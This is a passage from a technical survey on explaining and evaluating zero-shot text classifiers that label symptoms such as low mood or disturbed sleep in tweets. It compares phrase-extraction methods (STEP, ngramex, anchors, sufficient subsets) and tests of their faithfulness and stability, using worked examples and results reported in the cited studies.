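Suppose any other removal at each step would have left a lower score. The search then removes "I", "feel", "like", "utter" and finally "shit". With τ = 0.50, "shit" alone is enough. If the remaining words, "I feel like utter", score 0.22, the search stops and returns only this one-word explanation. Its Explanation Index would be 0.

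The first step takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 runs of the classifier for a five-word text and 210 for a 20-word tweet. A 20-word tweet also has 210 unbroken phrases, so scoring every phrase and returning the shortest that passes would take the same number of runs. But that search would miss sufficient sets whose words are not next to each other.

The number of subsets can indicate whether parts of a text support the label separately or only together. In the earlier example "Can't sleep. Awake at 3 am.", the two sentences scored 0.943 and 0.881 on their own. If each sentence is treated as one unit and τ is 0.85, the search returns both as separate reasons. In "It's 3 am, and I am still awake," the phrases "3 am" and "still awake" scored 0.10 and 0.30 alone but 0.80 together. With τ = 0.50, they form one subset with two parts. STEP's list would not show this difference.

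Carter and colleagues tested the method on neural networks that predicted ratings from beer reviews. In one review, they found three separate subsets of words, each enough for a positive aroma rating. They also selected words with LIME and other attribution methods. These selections often scored well below the threshold when they had as many words as the sufficient subsets, and they had to be much longer to reach it. This result favors backward selection, though it was the only method compared that was designed to meet the threshold.

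Because the subsets cannot share words, the search can miss a reason. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) gives an example in which "Tastes" with "good" and "Tastes" with "refreshing" are each sufficient. Once the search finds one pair, it cannot reuse "Tastes", so it never returns the other. The same could easily happen in tweets with "can't" or "no".

As with delta debugging, a smaller subset may exist elsewhere in the text. Finding the smallest one can be very hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites results showing that, under a related definition, the problem is NP-hard for decision trees and harder still for neural networks. (No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case.) For a tweet, requiring the explanation to be one unbroken phrase mostly avoids this difficulty.

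### Anchors: words that keep the label in other texts

A phrase that gets the same label as the full text when classified alone may not keep that label in a different sentence. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an explanation that must also work in similar texts. An anchor is a set of words from the text that, when kept in place, almost always preserves the prediction even if the other words change.

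To test a candidate, the method keeps its words and replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, with similar words more likely to be chosen. The candidate's precision is the share of these variants that get the original label. Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of 0.95. Among the candidates that pass, the method selects the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of variants it applies to when they are made with no words held fixed. Short anchors usually have higher coverage because they impose fewer conditions.

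The search builds anchors one word at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. It samples more variants only when necessary to distinguish between candidates. For a positive prediction on "This movie is not bad," the anchor consists of the words "not" and "bad".

On the depression tweet, an anchor might well be longer than the sufficient subset. People also use "shit" for things in general, or to say that something is excellent. Suppose 70% of the variants that contain "shit" get the label "feeling worthless", but 96% of those that contain both "feel" and "shit" do. Then "shit" alone is not precise enough to be an anchor, and the anchor is "feel" and "shit" together.

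This makes anchors useful for predicting what a classifier will do. In one study, 26 students tried to predict how a model would answer written questions about two images. Their predictions after seeing one anchor were right 93% of the time for one image and 99% for the other, compared with 58% and 76% after one LIME explanation. They also made predictions for fewer questions, about 30% compared with 72% and 54% for LIME, because they could see when an anchor didn't apply. The study didn't include text classification, but the same benefit seems likely there.

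Anchors become long when the top two labels have similar probabilities. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicted a high income with a probability of 0.57, and the anchor needed nine of the person's twelve recorded attributes. A tweet whose top two symptoms are nearly tied would probably have a long anchor too. The method can always return an anchor, because the full text qualifies as one. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), a mathematical analysis of the method, treats an explanation that uses more than half of a document as uninterpretable. A long anchor is still a useful sign that small changes to the text could change the label.

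### "Great" inside "not great"

A stricter requirement is that every text containing the phrase gets the same label. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is possible. For example, a classifier should label the one-word review "great" as positive and "not great" as negative, but both contain the word "great". Even the whole first review therefore can't guarantee its label.

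They proved that a method can always find sufficient explanations of this strict kind only if no text is contained in another text with a different label. They then counted how often real datasets violate this condition. In SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled by sentiment, 14,105 of the 66,973 items (21%) are contained in an item with the opposite label. The figure is so high because SST-2 includes phrases from syntax trees as separate items, whereas full tweets rarely contain one another. STEP also gives the classifier phrases from syntax trees, so the problem applies to it too.

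Most practical methods, including sufficient input subsets, use a weaker requirement that the label stay the same when the other words are deleted from this particular text. The full text always meets this requirement. Weinbauer and colleagues point out that it can also be trivial. If every part of a text gets the same label, any fragment meets the requirement, and so does an empty text.

This is a real risk when the classifier must choose a label. If it labels an empty text "feeling worthless", it will probably give "me" the same label. Carter and colleagues return no explanation when an uninformative input already reaches the threshold. STEP could include the same check, which would take one extra run.

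### Word budgets and penalties

The simplest way to control length is a fixed budget. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, used 20% of the words as the standard length for sentiment, news and reading comprehension, and 10% for medical abstracts. Twenty percent is one word of "I feel like utter shit" and about four words of an average 18-word sentence in their sentiment data. The Monte Carlo tree search for stress also used a budget, with a minimum and a maximum.

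Budgets make methods easy to compare because every explanation of the same text has the same length. But a tweet with one telling word gets as long an explanation as an equally long tweet with evidence throughout. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore set the length for each text, using the budget only as an upper limit. They removed the top-ranked word, then the top two, and so on, and kept the length at which the removal changed the classifier's output most.

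Removing the resulting explanations changed the prediction more than removing explanations of a fixed length. This is expected, because the method chooses the length by almost the same measure. Removing more words usually changes the output more, so the method probably also tends to choose lengths near the upper limit. It is better for finding influential words than for keeping explanations short.

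Another option is to subtract a penalty for each word. Some models learn to select an explanation and predict the label from it, and their training often includes such a penalty. For a list of phrases that already have scores, the rule is to choose the phrase with the highest value of

f(p) − λ × (number of words in p)

where f(p) is the membership score and λ is the penalty per word. In the table of made-up scores, a penalty of 0.01 selects "feel like utter shit" and a penalty of 0.02 selects "shit". The switch comes at about 0.017, where the long phrase's advantage of 0.05 equals the cost of its three extra words. A suitable λ for cosine similarity may be quite wrong for entailment probabilities, so it needs adjusting for each classifier.

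All these rules are based on the assumption that shorter explanations are better for the reader. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* They trained a model that selects a given percentage of the words in a film review and predicts the review's sentiment from them. They then showed only the selected words to crowd workers, who guessed the model's label for 100 reviews.

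When shown a selected 10% of the words, people guessed correctly 61% of the time, compared with 63% for randomly chosen words. Longer selections did better than random ones, and the improvement began to level off at around 40% of the text. The study shows that a very short explanation can be enough for the classifier but almost useless to a person. It covered only one model and one kind of text, so the 40% figure may not apply to tweets.

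### When a longer explanation is right

Short explanations can mislead, most clearly when they omit a negation. Shen and colleagues describe a review containing the phrase "not life-affirming". Their model, limited to selecting 20% of the text, chose "life-affirming" without the "not", which makes the reviewer's opinion look reversed.

"No one understands me" is just as difficult, because none of the rules returns the complaint itself. With the scores invented for it earlier, the smallest phrase that keeps the label is "me". A minimum score of 0.40 and a budget of half the words both select "No one". A penalty per word does too, because "No one" scores higher than the full tweet.

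An anchor is more likely to include "understands". Variants that keep only "No one" might include "No one beats me" or "No one likes Mondays", which the classifier should not label as feeling worthless. If it doesn't, the anchor has to include "understands" as well. But if the classifier ignores everything after "No one", then "No one" correctly identifies what it relied on.

To explain what the tweet expresses, STEP could use the tweet's syntax tree to lengthen phrases affected by negation. When a phrase contains a negation, or a negation elsewhere applies to it, STEP could replace the phrase with the smallest clause that contains both. In "Work was fine, but no one understands me," this would return "no one understands me" and leave out the part about work. STEP would need a list of negating words and a reasonably accurate parse, and it should check that the classifier gives the longer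 phrase the same label as the whole tweet.

Longer explanations are also the right choice when phrases support the label only in combination. A longer explanation can show "3 am" and "still awake" as a single reason, with a gap between them, instead of listing them as if each were enough on its own.

The choice can matter less for tweets, because the whole text fits on the screen. A program can highlight the short phrase where it occurs, so the reader also sees the words around it. A reader who sees "No one" highlighted in "No one understands me" won't mistake what the writer meant. When phrases appear away from their texts, for example in a table of common expressions for each symptom, the full clause is safer.

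## Testing whether the phrases are faithful to the classifier

The Alberta group didn't report a faithfulness test for STEP or ngramex. Farruque and colleagues graded their explanations with the Explanation Index, which doesn't measure whether a phrase influenced the label. Farruque used the same index in the thesis.

Faithfulness is easy to test by changing the text, scoring it again and comparing the two scores. The test requires no access to the model's internals and no correct labels, so it works just as well on tweets that the classifier got wrong.

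### Keeping the phrases and removing them

Let f(x) be the membership score of a text x for the label the classifier assigned to it, and let e be the words in the explanation. The two standard measures are

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only e)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

A faithful explanation should have a small sufficiency value, because its words alone nearly reproduce the score. It should have a large comprehensiveness value, because the score collapses without those words. For STEP, the procedure could go like this:

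1. Classify the full text and record its top label and score.
2. Choose a number of words, k. Take phrases from the top of STEP's list until they cover k different words, skipping the whole text.
3. Score a text made of only those words, then the original text without them. Use the label from step 1 both times, even if another label now scores higher.
4. Repeat step 3 with random phrases of the same lengths.
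5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other values of k, and average over many texts.

Step 2 skips the whole text. STEP always lists it, and removing it would leave nothing, so any explanation that included it would look perfectly comprehensive.

The random phrases in step 4 show how much the score falls when any words are removed. On short texts, one can test every alternative instead of sampling. A 20-word tweet has 18 unbroken three-word phrases, so a three-word explanation has 17 alternatives. A phrase chosen at random would lower the score more than the other 17 about one time in 18. An explanation that causes the largest drop on one tweet is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, but it would be strong evidence if this happened on most of 50 tweets.

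Step 5 guards against choosing a length that makes the results look better. Delaunay averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, rounding each count up and dropping repeats. For a 20-word tweet, this means 1, 2, 4 and 10 words. Reporting the result for each length is also worthwhile, because an explanation that beats random phrases only at ten words is of little use to someone who will see two.

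### Why STEP passes half of the test automatically

Some researchers record only whether the label changes, not how much the score changes. By this measure, an explanation is sufficient if its words alone get the same label as the full text. STEP and ngramex already keep a phrase only if the classifier gives it that label when the phrase is the only input, so every phrase passes the test. Every phrase would pass even if the classifier were broken and labelled every input "feeling worthless".

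Using scores instead of labels doesn't solve the problem. The sufficiency of a single phrase p is f(x) − f(p), and f(x) is the same for every phrase in the text, so when STEP sorts phrases from highest to lowest f(p), it also sorts them from best to worst sufficiency. If its top phrase beats random phrases on sufficiency, this mainly shows that STEP sorted the phrases correctly.

Keeping several phrases at once makes the test less circular, because the classifier may label the joined phrases differently from each phrase alone, but the test still gives STEP an advantage.

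Removal is more informative because it plays no part in how STEP chooses its phrases. Take the tweet "No one understands me", with the scores invented for it earlier. The phrase "No one" scores 0.52 alone and the whole tweet scores 0.46, so sufficiency is −0.06, which is better than the 0 the phrase would get by matching the tweet's score. Removing "No one" leaves "understands me", which scores 0.24, so comprehensiveness is 0.22 and the label changes. STEP's procedure did not guarantee this result, so it is some evidence that the classifier relied on "No one".

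Methods that rank words by removing them have the opposite advantage, since comprehensiveness is close to what they already measure. If STEP did worse than SHAP on comprehensiveness, part of the gap would come from this advantage. Comparing STEP with random phrases avoids the problem.

### When removing a good phrase changes little

Low comprehensiveness doesn't prove that the classifier ignored a phrase. Suppose someone tweets "Haven't slept in days. Up all night again." and STEP's top phrase below the root is the first sentence. All the scores here are invented:

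| Text given to the classifier | Score for disturbed sleep | Fall from the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Haven't slept in days. Up all night again. | 0.90 | |
| Haven't slept in days. | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Up all night again. | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| (empty) | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The phrase has an excellent sufficiency of 0.05, but its comprehensiveness of 0.10 looks poor because the two sentences are redundant, like those in "Can't sleep. Awake at 3 am." Measured in log-odds, the fall from removing the phrase alone would look somewhat larger, but it would still be less than a fifth of the total fall.

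The same 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 could also come from a classifier whose scores depend little on either sentence. If an empty text scored 0.75, almost any input would score about 0.80, and the phrase would contribute very little. Scoring an empty text helps distinguish the two cases.

Removing all the listed phrases together deals with redundancy. STEP would list both sentences here, and removing both lowers the score by 0.80. The test is most useful for short lists on long texts. If an explanation contains 80% of the words, a random selection of the same size will share about 80% of its words with the explanation, so the two selections can hardly differ.

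### Why the amount of text has to match

Longer explanations have an advantage on both measures, because keeping more words leaves the text closer to the original and deleting more words removes more of the evidence.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows how far this can distort a comparison. It examines a "soft" version of the test for methods that give each word an attribution between 0 and 1. The attribution becomes the probability of keeping the word, so a word with 0.9 survives nine times out of ten. Methods with higher average attributions therefore keep more text. On film reviews, with the language model Llama, the results were as follows (higher is better for this version of sufficiency):

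| Source of the attributions | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random numbers beat every established method in the table, simply because they kept about four times as many words or more.

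The paper solves this by raising all of a method's attributions to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target. For example, squaring attributions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.36 but keeps their order. With the averages matched, random numbers came last on sufficiency for the same reviews, both with Llama and a second model, Mistral.

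Even with matching, comparison with a random baseline exposed some weak methods. On the removal measure, averaged over five datasets, random numbers did as well as or better than three of the eight other methods on each model.

STEP's phrases are either in the explanation or out of it, so matching only requires counting words. The two methods' published phrases for "I feel like utter shit" happen to match already. STEP's top two, "feel like utter shit" and "shit", cover four different words. So do ngramex's, "I feel like" and "feel like utter". Using the scores invented for this tweet earlier, plus a made-up 0.15 for "I", the test gives:

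| Method | Words kept | Sufficiency | Words left after removal | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEP | feel like utter shit | −0.09 | I | 0.38 |
| ngramex | I feel like utter | 0.31 | shit | −0.04 |

Removing ngramex's explanation makes the classifier slightly more confident, although the Explanation Index ranked ngramex above STEP on this tweet. The example also shows that the label-based version of sufficiency is a weak test, since both of ngramex's phrases passed it.

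### Single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases

No published test compares STEP with single-word explanations. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) gives some idea of what to expect, because it compares related methods whose explanations are made of single tokens, pairs of tokens or pairs of phrases.

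They used two datasets in which every input has two parts. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, it checks a claim against evidence. Each pair links a token or phrase from one part to one from the other. An entailment classifier also has a two-part input, the tweet and the sentence naming the label, so a pair could link "awake" to "insomnia".

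Sun and colleagues trained the language models BERT and BART on each of the two datasets. They calculated attributions with Shapley values, with the model's attention weights, and with integrated gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each token. This gave 12 comparisons, one for each combination of model, dataset and technique. They built the phrases with a clustering algorithm instead of a parser. The algorithm grouped tokens that had strong links across the two parts, and neighboring tokens in a group became a phrase.

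To match the lengths, Sun and colleagues took the top three phrase pairs for each input and counted the distinct tokens in them. They took single tokens or token pairs from the top of the other rankings until they had the same number of tokens. They replaced removed tokens with the model's mask token and counted how often the label changed. They also compared each kind of explanation with random selections of about the same size.

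The table shows how often each kind of explanation came out best in the 12 comparisons. The last column, counted from the published scores, shows how often each kind agreed with human annotators better than its own random baseline did.

| Kind of explanation | Most comprehensive | Most sufficient | Beat random on human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Token pairs | 5 | 2 | 8 |
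| Phrase pairs | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Phrase pairs were never the most comprehensive. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the extra words that make a phrase readable but don't affect the prediction. When every explanation has the same number of words, words like "of" and "the" take up part of a phrase's length. These words help when the model is given only the explanation, because they make the text coherent. STEP's phrases would probably show the same pattern.

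These counts don't show how large the differences were. Single tokens and phrase pairs always beat their random baselines on comprehensiveness, whereas token pairs based on integrated gradients mostly did worse than random. On sufficiency, both kinds of pairs had trouble beating random selections on FEVER, which has longer inputs. (The paper's formula for sufficiency makes high scores good, but its chart captions mark low scores as better. Anyone reusing the code should check the direction first.)

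The human-agreement scores need even more care. They measure how near the top of a ranking the annotators' tokens appear, with a maximum of 100. With BERT on SNLI, phrase pairs scored between 75.6 and 78.3, about the same as random phrase pairs, which scored 77.0.

A stricter measure required the explanation to link the same parts of the input that the annotators had linked. On SNLI, phrase pairs based on BERT's attention scored 57.4 on this measure, compared with 33.8 for random pairs, so the attention-based pairs did capture some of the links that people saw.

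Sun and colleagues conclude that comprehensiveness trades off against agreement with people. Shapley values, for example, did well on comprehensiveness, but pairs based on them generally agreed less with the annotators' links. This is a good reason not to use human agreement as a substitute for a faithfulness test. However, both models in the study are small and were trained on the task, so the size of the trade-off could be quite different for a zero-shot classifier.

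### Deletion tests on newer decision models

Delaunay's November 2026 audit is closer to current zero-shot practice. It covers five open models similar to Jev, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The deletion tests used 100 inputs and the smallest model, Tev1-0.8B. Some inputs came from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people highlighted the words that justify each label. The others were artificial hospital triage notes.

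Delaunay compared single-word removal with three methods that test many combinations of words: LIME, KernelSHAP, and KernelSHAP applied to log-odds, known as logit-link SHAP. On the three-way e-SNLI question, they did as follows:

| Method | Comprehensiveness, probability | Comprehensiveness, log-odds | Sufficiency | Share of top words that people also chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-link SHAP | 0.664 | 4.93 | 0.287 | 57% |
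| LIME | 0.663 | 4.80 | 0.289 | 58% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 4.71 | 0.260 | 57% |
| Single-word removal | 0.591 | 4.14 | 0.277 | 59% |
| Random | 0.195 | 1.50 | 0.528 | 22% |

All four methods are far better than random. The three that test combinations also beat single-word removal on comprehensiveness, but the differences among them are too small to matter. Their order changed when Delaunay turned the task into a yes/no question, with LIME scoring 5.14 in log-odds, KernelSHAP 4.99 and logit-link SHAP 4.81.

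Across four models, Delaunay found that logit-link SHAP was significantly better than ordinary KernelSHAP when comprehensiveness was measured in log-odds (p = 0.004), but found no detectable difference when it was measured in probabilities (p = 0.61). The log-odds result is not surprising, because logit-link SHAP is fitted to log-odds.

Single-word removal was the least comprehensive method but agreed slightly better with people than the other methods did. The same pattern was clearer in the triage notes, each of which had one or two sentences that justified its level of urgency. Between 55% and 56% of the top words from single-word removal fell in those sentences, compared with 48% to 49% for the two SHAP methods and about a third for random words.

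A faithful explanation may look wrong. In one triage note, the patient had been having a seizure for over five minutes and was in shock. KernelSHAP gave "seizing" an attribution of 0.27 and "emergency" 0.22. "Emergency" came from the opening sentence, in which the patient "presents to the emergency department", as every patient in the data did. A clinician would never cite it as a reason. If the attribution is right, the model was relying on a word that doesn't distinguish this patient from the others, which a developer would want to know.

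Sufficiency was often negative on the triage notes, meaning that the top words alone scored higher than the full note. The average difference was 0.12 for logit-link SHAP on the yes/no question. The ordinary sentences in the notes apparently diluted the evidence. STEP's phrases can outscore the full tweet for the same reason.

### The objection that cut-up texts are unnatural

Both measures depend on how the classifier scores text with words removed. Models learn from text that people wrote, and people rarely write "understands me" as a complete message or leave a gap in the middle of a sentence. The score may fall because the classifier lost evidence or because the input was unusual.

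Delaunay's results suggest that strangeness has a real effect. Delaunay ran the deletion tests twice, once deleting words and once replacing them with the placeholder "[MASK]". For the three-way e-SNLI question, comprehensiveness changed like this:

| Words removed | Deleted | Replaced with "[MASK]" |
|---|---|---|
| Top words from logit-link SHAP | 0.664 | 0.598 |
| Random words | 0.195 | 0.297 |
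| Difference | 0.469 | 0.301 |

Replacing random words with placeholders appeared about 50% more damaging than deleting them. The words were gone in both cases, so the extra damage must come from how the model handles the placeholder. With placeholders, the phrases' advantage over random words also shrank by more than a third. Someone who tested only one kind of removal could easily mistake some of this effect for evidence about the words.

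The most practical reply is that removing random phrases also makes the text strange. If removing STEP's phrase lowers the score much more than removing other phrases of the same length, strangeness can't explain the whole difference. But some removals damage a sentence more than others. Removing "still awake" leaves "It's 3 am, and I am", which sounds incomplete, while removing "and I am" leaves "It's 3 am, still awake", which reads like a text message. A stricter baseline would match phrases by grammatical category as well as length, and STEP's syntax tree already contains these categories.

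Another option, which some attribution methods use, is to replace the phrase with plausible words instead of leaving a gap. The new words must not express the same symptom, or the score will stay high even if the classifier relied on the original phrase.

Soft masking is also partly a response to this objection, since it doesn't delete all the top words at once. But it sets some of the model's internal word vectors to zero, so the altered input still isn't natural text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* acknowledges this limitation. Soft masking also requires access to those vectors, which most commercial services don't provide.

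The objection is more serious for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness. For a two-word explanation of a 20-word tweet, the sufficiency test gives the classifier only those two words, while the comprehensiveness test gives it the other 18, which are usually much closer to something a person might write. This is another reason to prefer removal when testing STEP. The objection also applies to STEP itself, because it chooses its phrases by classifying fragments.

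### Cases where the true cause is known

The best way to avoid the objection is to build examples whose labels have a known cause. We can then check whether an explanation is right or wrong instead of inferring its quality from damaged text.

Delaunay tested the phrases' faithfulness by adding rules to the model's input. The model received a routine hospital note that it would normally rate as not urgent, with an instruction to rate it "immediate" if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Some rules needed one code word, some accepted any of several, and some needed two together. Others mentioned a decoy word that appeared in the note but was not supposed to affect the rating. Each of the 86 cases had a three-way and a yes/no question.

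Delaunay scored only the cases in which the model followed the rule, since otherwise the code words weren't the cause. The smallest model obeyed only 34% of the time, while the larger ones obeyed between 88% and 97% of the time. The table shows how many of the code words each method ranked at the top, for four of the models together:

| Rule | Single-word removal | LIME | KernelSHAP | Logit-link SHAP | Random |
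|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Either of two words | 71% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Any of three words | 64% | 57% | 100% | 100% | 41% |
| Both of two words | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% | 23% |
| One word, with a decoy | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Single-word removal failed, as expected, when either of two words was enough on its own. Deleting one left the probability at 0.97 or higher, so neither looked important. The sleep tweet had the same redundancy problem, but here we know what the model relied on. LIME's poor result with three words is more surprising, because LIME tests combinations of words.

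Each row covers only 22 to 28 evaluations, and the same notes were reused across models, so the results aren't independent. There were probably few distinct notes, because random rankings found 41% of the words in one row and none in another, which would be unlikely with a large and varied sample. KernelSHAP's perfect scores are still impressive, but they come from simple rules about unusual words. KernelSHAP might not find the reason for a real symptom label, where the evidence is spread over ordinary words.

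Sun's later thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes a test that doesn't need artificial rules. It gives a language model a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training. If the model would normally answer "Havana" but answers "Accra" when given a passage containing that name, that answer must come from the passage. A good explanation should therefore highlight "Accra".

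All four explanation methods tested this way, on five language models, had serious weaknesses. They became less accurate as the passages grew longer. With two passages, some methods favored the earlier one and others the later one, regardless of which the answer came from. Integrated gradients and attention, two of the most widely used techniques, were inaccurate in most test situations. These results are much less encouraging than those from the planted rules, probably because the texts were longer and more natural.

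Nobody seems to have tested STEP on planted rules, but it would be easy with any classifier that accepts a written description of each label. One could describe a label as "disturbed sleep, or any message containing the word velvet", then add "velvet" to tweets about lunch. After confirming that the word changes the predicted label, one would check whether it appears in STEP's top phrase.

STEP should do well when either of two words is enough to produce the label on its own, and badly when the label requires both, as with "3 am" and "awake". Single-word removal has the opposite strengths, so running both methods would catch cases that one alone would miss.

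A model that averages word vectors can't follow such a rule, but the rule is unnecessary because we can calculate each word's contribution to the cosine similarity directly and compare these contributions with STEP's ranking.

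## Testing whether the explanation is stable

Suppose STEP explains a tweet's label, "disturbed sleep", with the phrase "still awake". Someone then deletes a comma from the tweet and runs the program again. If the classifier now returns "low mood", the phrases should change too, because STEP is explaining a different label. If the classifier returns "disturbed sleep" again but STEP ranks "3 am" first, the explanation is unstable.

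A stability test has to keep these two outcomes apart. For one text and one change, it could go like this:

1. Classify the original text. Record its label, the descriptor that matched best, and the top phrases, leaving out the whole text.
2. Make the change and classify the text again.
3. If the label is different, count a label change and make no comparison of phrases.
4. If the label is the same, run the explanation method again and compare the two lists of phrases.

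Over many texts, one reports both the share of labels that stayed the same and the average similarity of the explanations. The similarity alone can mislead, because the texts that keep their labels tend to be the clear ones. If a classifier keeps only 60% of its labels, its explanations are compared only on its easiest tweets, so they may look more stable than those of a classifier that keeps 95%.

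Step 3 checks the classifier's output because a small change to a text can have a large effect on it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, notes that removing a comma can change a model's output. It concludes that the similarity of two inputs is an unreliable basis for judging faithfulness.

Recording the descriptor in step 1 shows when a typo has changed the best-matching descriptor but not the label. For example, if a typo moves the text's best match from "insomnia" to "hypersomnia", the label is still disturbed sleep, but STEP scores every phrase against the new descriptor.

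### What to change

Each test should change one thing at a time. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, found that changing a language model's input generally affected the model more than changing its written reasoning. They suggest that one can judge a model's self-consistency fairly only within one type of change. For the same reason, one shouldn't compare STEP's stability under typos with ngramex's stability under paraphrase.

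| Change | Can it affect STEP? | Can it affect ngramex? | Can the text's label change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and punctuation | Yes, through the parser and the classifier | Yes, through the classifier | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parser | Yes | No | No |
| Phrase length n | No | Yes | No |
| Starting point of the window | No | Only if the code partitions the text | No |
| Label descriptors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
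| Wording of the hypothesis | Yes, with an entailment classifier | Yes, with an entailment classifier | Yes |
| Classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Changing the parser, n or the starting point doesn't affect the label for the whole text, so any difference in the phrases comes from the explanation method. Differences after a paraphrase or a change of classifier are harder to interpret. After a paraphrase, the classifier may reach the same label from different words, and a faithful explanation should then change too. A new classifier may also rely on different words, so disagreement between two classifiers' explanations isn't necessarily a fault in either.

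Changing the parser has a limited effect on STEP. A phrase's score doesn't depend on the tree, so phrases that appear in both trees keep their scores and relative order. The list changes only where one tree contains a phrase that the other lacks. Testing this would take little computation, because only the new phrases need scoring.

If the parse and the best descriptor stay the same, a typo changes only the scores of phrases that contain the misspelled word. In methods that remove words from the full text, a typo can change most of the scores, because most of the texts being scored still contain the misspelled word.

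For ngramex, the starting point matters a great deal if the program partitions the text. "I feel like utter shit" splits into threes in three ways:

- "I feel like", "utter shit"
- "I", "feel like utter", "shit"
- "I feel", "like utter shit"

When a text is split into non-overlapping n-grams, moving the starting point changes every phrase, so the top phrase has to change whatever the classifier does. A sliding window has no starting point to vary. Changing n also replaces every phrase, so comparing explanations across values of n is useful only with a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping phrases.

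The wording of the labels should stay the same when the classifier changes. Aarab does this across four model families, using a sentence such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive" as an entailment hypothesis, a text to embed, a document to rank, or an option in a multiple-choice prompt. The classifier should also stay the same when the descriptors change. Farruque's index scores differ greatly between descriptor sets, which suggests that STEP's lists depend heavily on the descriptors.

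The STEP and ngramex algorithms that Farruque and colleagues published have no random step, so the same text should always give the same list once the parser and classifier are fixed. LIME scores random selections of words, so its explanation of the same text can change between runs. Some hosted language models also return slightly different numbers on repeated calls, though Delaunay found that the open decision models in the audit returned identical numbers. It makes sense to begin any stability test by running the unchanged text twice.

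### Measuring the difference between two explanations

Word overlap, also called the Jaccard index, is the number of words that appear in both explanations divided by the number that appear in either. "Feel like utter shit" and "utter shit" share two words out of four, so their overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

This measure weights all words equally. "Feel like utter shit" and "feel like" also have an overlap of 2/4, although the shorter phrase lacks the words that matter. Phrases can also overlap by chance. The two four-word phrases in a five-word tweet share three words, so their overlap is 3/5 even if the method picked them at random. One should therefore report the average overlap of random phrases of the same lengths as a baseline.

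For typos, it is better to match words by position than by spelling, because otherwise "slep" will count as a new word. Matching by position doesn't help with paraphrases. "Can't sleep" and "unable to sleep" mean the same thing but share only one of their four distinct words.

A simpler measure is the share of texts that keep the same top phrase. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) uses the flip rate, which is the share of texts whose top word changes. It breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost word, so that ties don't look like instability. To estimate the uncertainty in this rate, it resamples the pairs of original and altered texts 10,000 times and recalculates the rate each time.

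The top phrase can change for trivial reasons. In the invented scores for "I feel like utter shit", "feel like utter shit" scores 0.62 and "shit" scores 0.57. If the longer phrase's score dropped by 0.06, "shit" would become the top phrase, and this would count as a complete change.

Rank correlation compares the order of two lists. Spearman's version is 1 when the order is the same and −1 when it is reversed. It works well for methods that score every word, but STEP and ngramex may return different phrases each time, and a correlation over two or three phrases means little. Rank-biased overlap can handle lists with different items:

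RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × (number of items shared by the top d of both lists) / d

The sum runs over d from 1 to the length of the lists, and a smaller p gives more weight to the top. Two identical lists of k items score 1 − pᵏ instead of 1. For lists of two phrases and p = 0.5, the maximum is 0.75, so scores for short lists need to be divided by their maximum.

These measures can disagree sharply, as an example from Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, shows. They used LIME to explain a classifier's diagnosis from a patient's description of heartburn. They then changed "a lot of heartburn" to "a lots of heartburn" and "I vomit a lot" to "I puked a lot". The top six words were:

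| Rank | Original text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn | heartburn |
| 2 | eat | choking |
| 3 | vomit | puked |
| 4 | choking | eat |
| 5 | feel | like |
| 6 | lot | pain |

The top word is the same, so the flip-rate measure shows no instability. Word overlap is only 3/9 (0.33), or 4/8 (0.50) if "puked" counts as "vomit". Rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5 is higher, at 0.74, because half the weight is on the top word, "heartburn".

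### How easily the labels change

The studies described here measured only labels, so they suggest how many cases step 3 will discard but don't show whether the explanation's phrases stay the same when the label does.

Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, trained BERT five times on the same entailment data, varying the settings and the random seed. The five models were almost equally good at entailment but very different as zero-shot classifiers:

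| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.0% | 90.8% |
| Yahoo question topics | 26.9% | 50.2% |
| News topics | 50.0% | 77.7% |
| Film-review sentiment | 66.1% | 70.9% |
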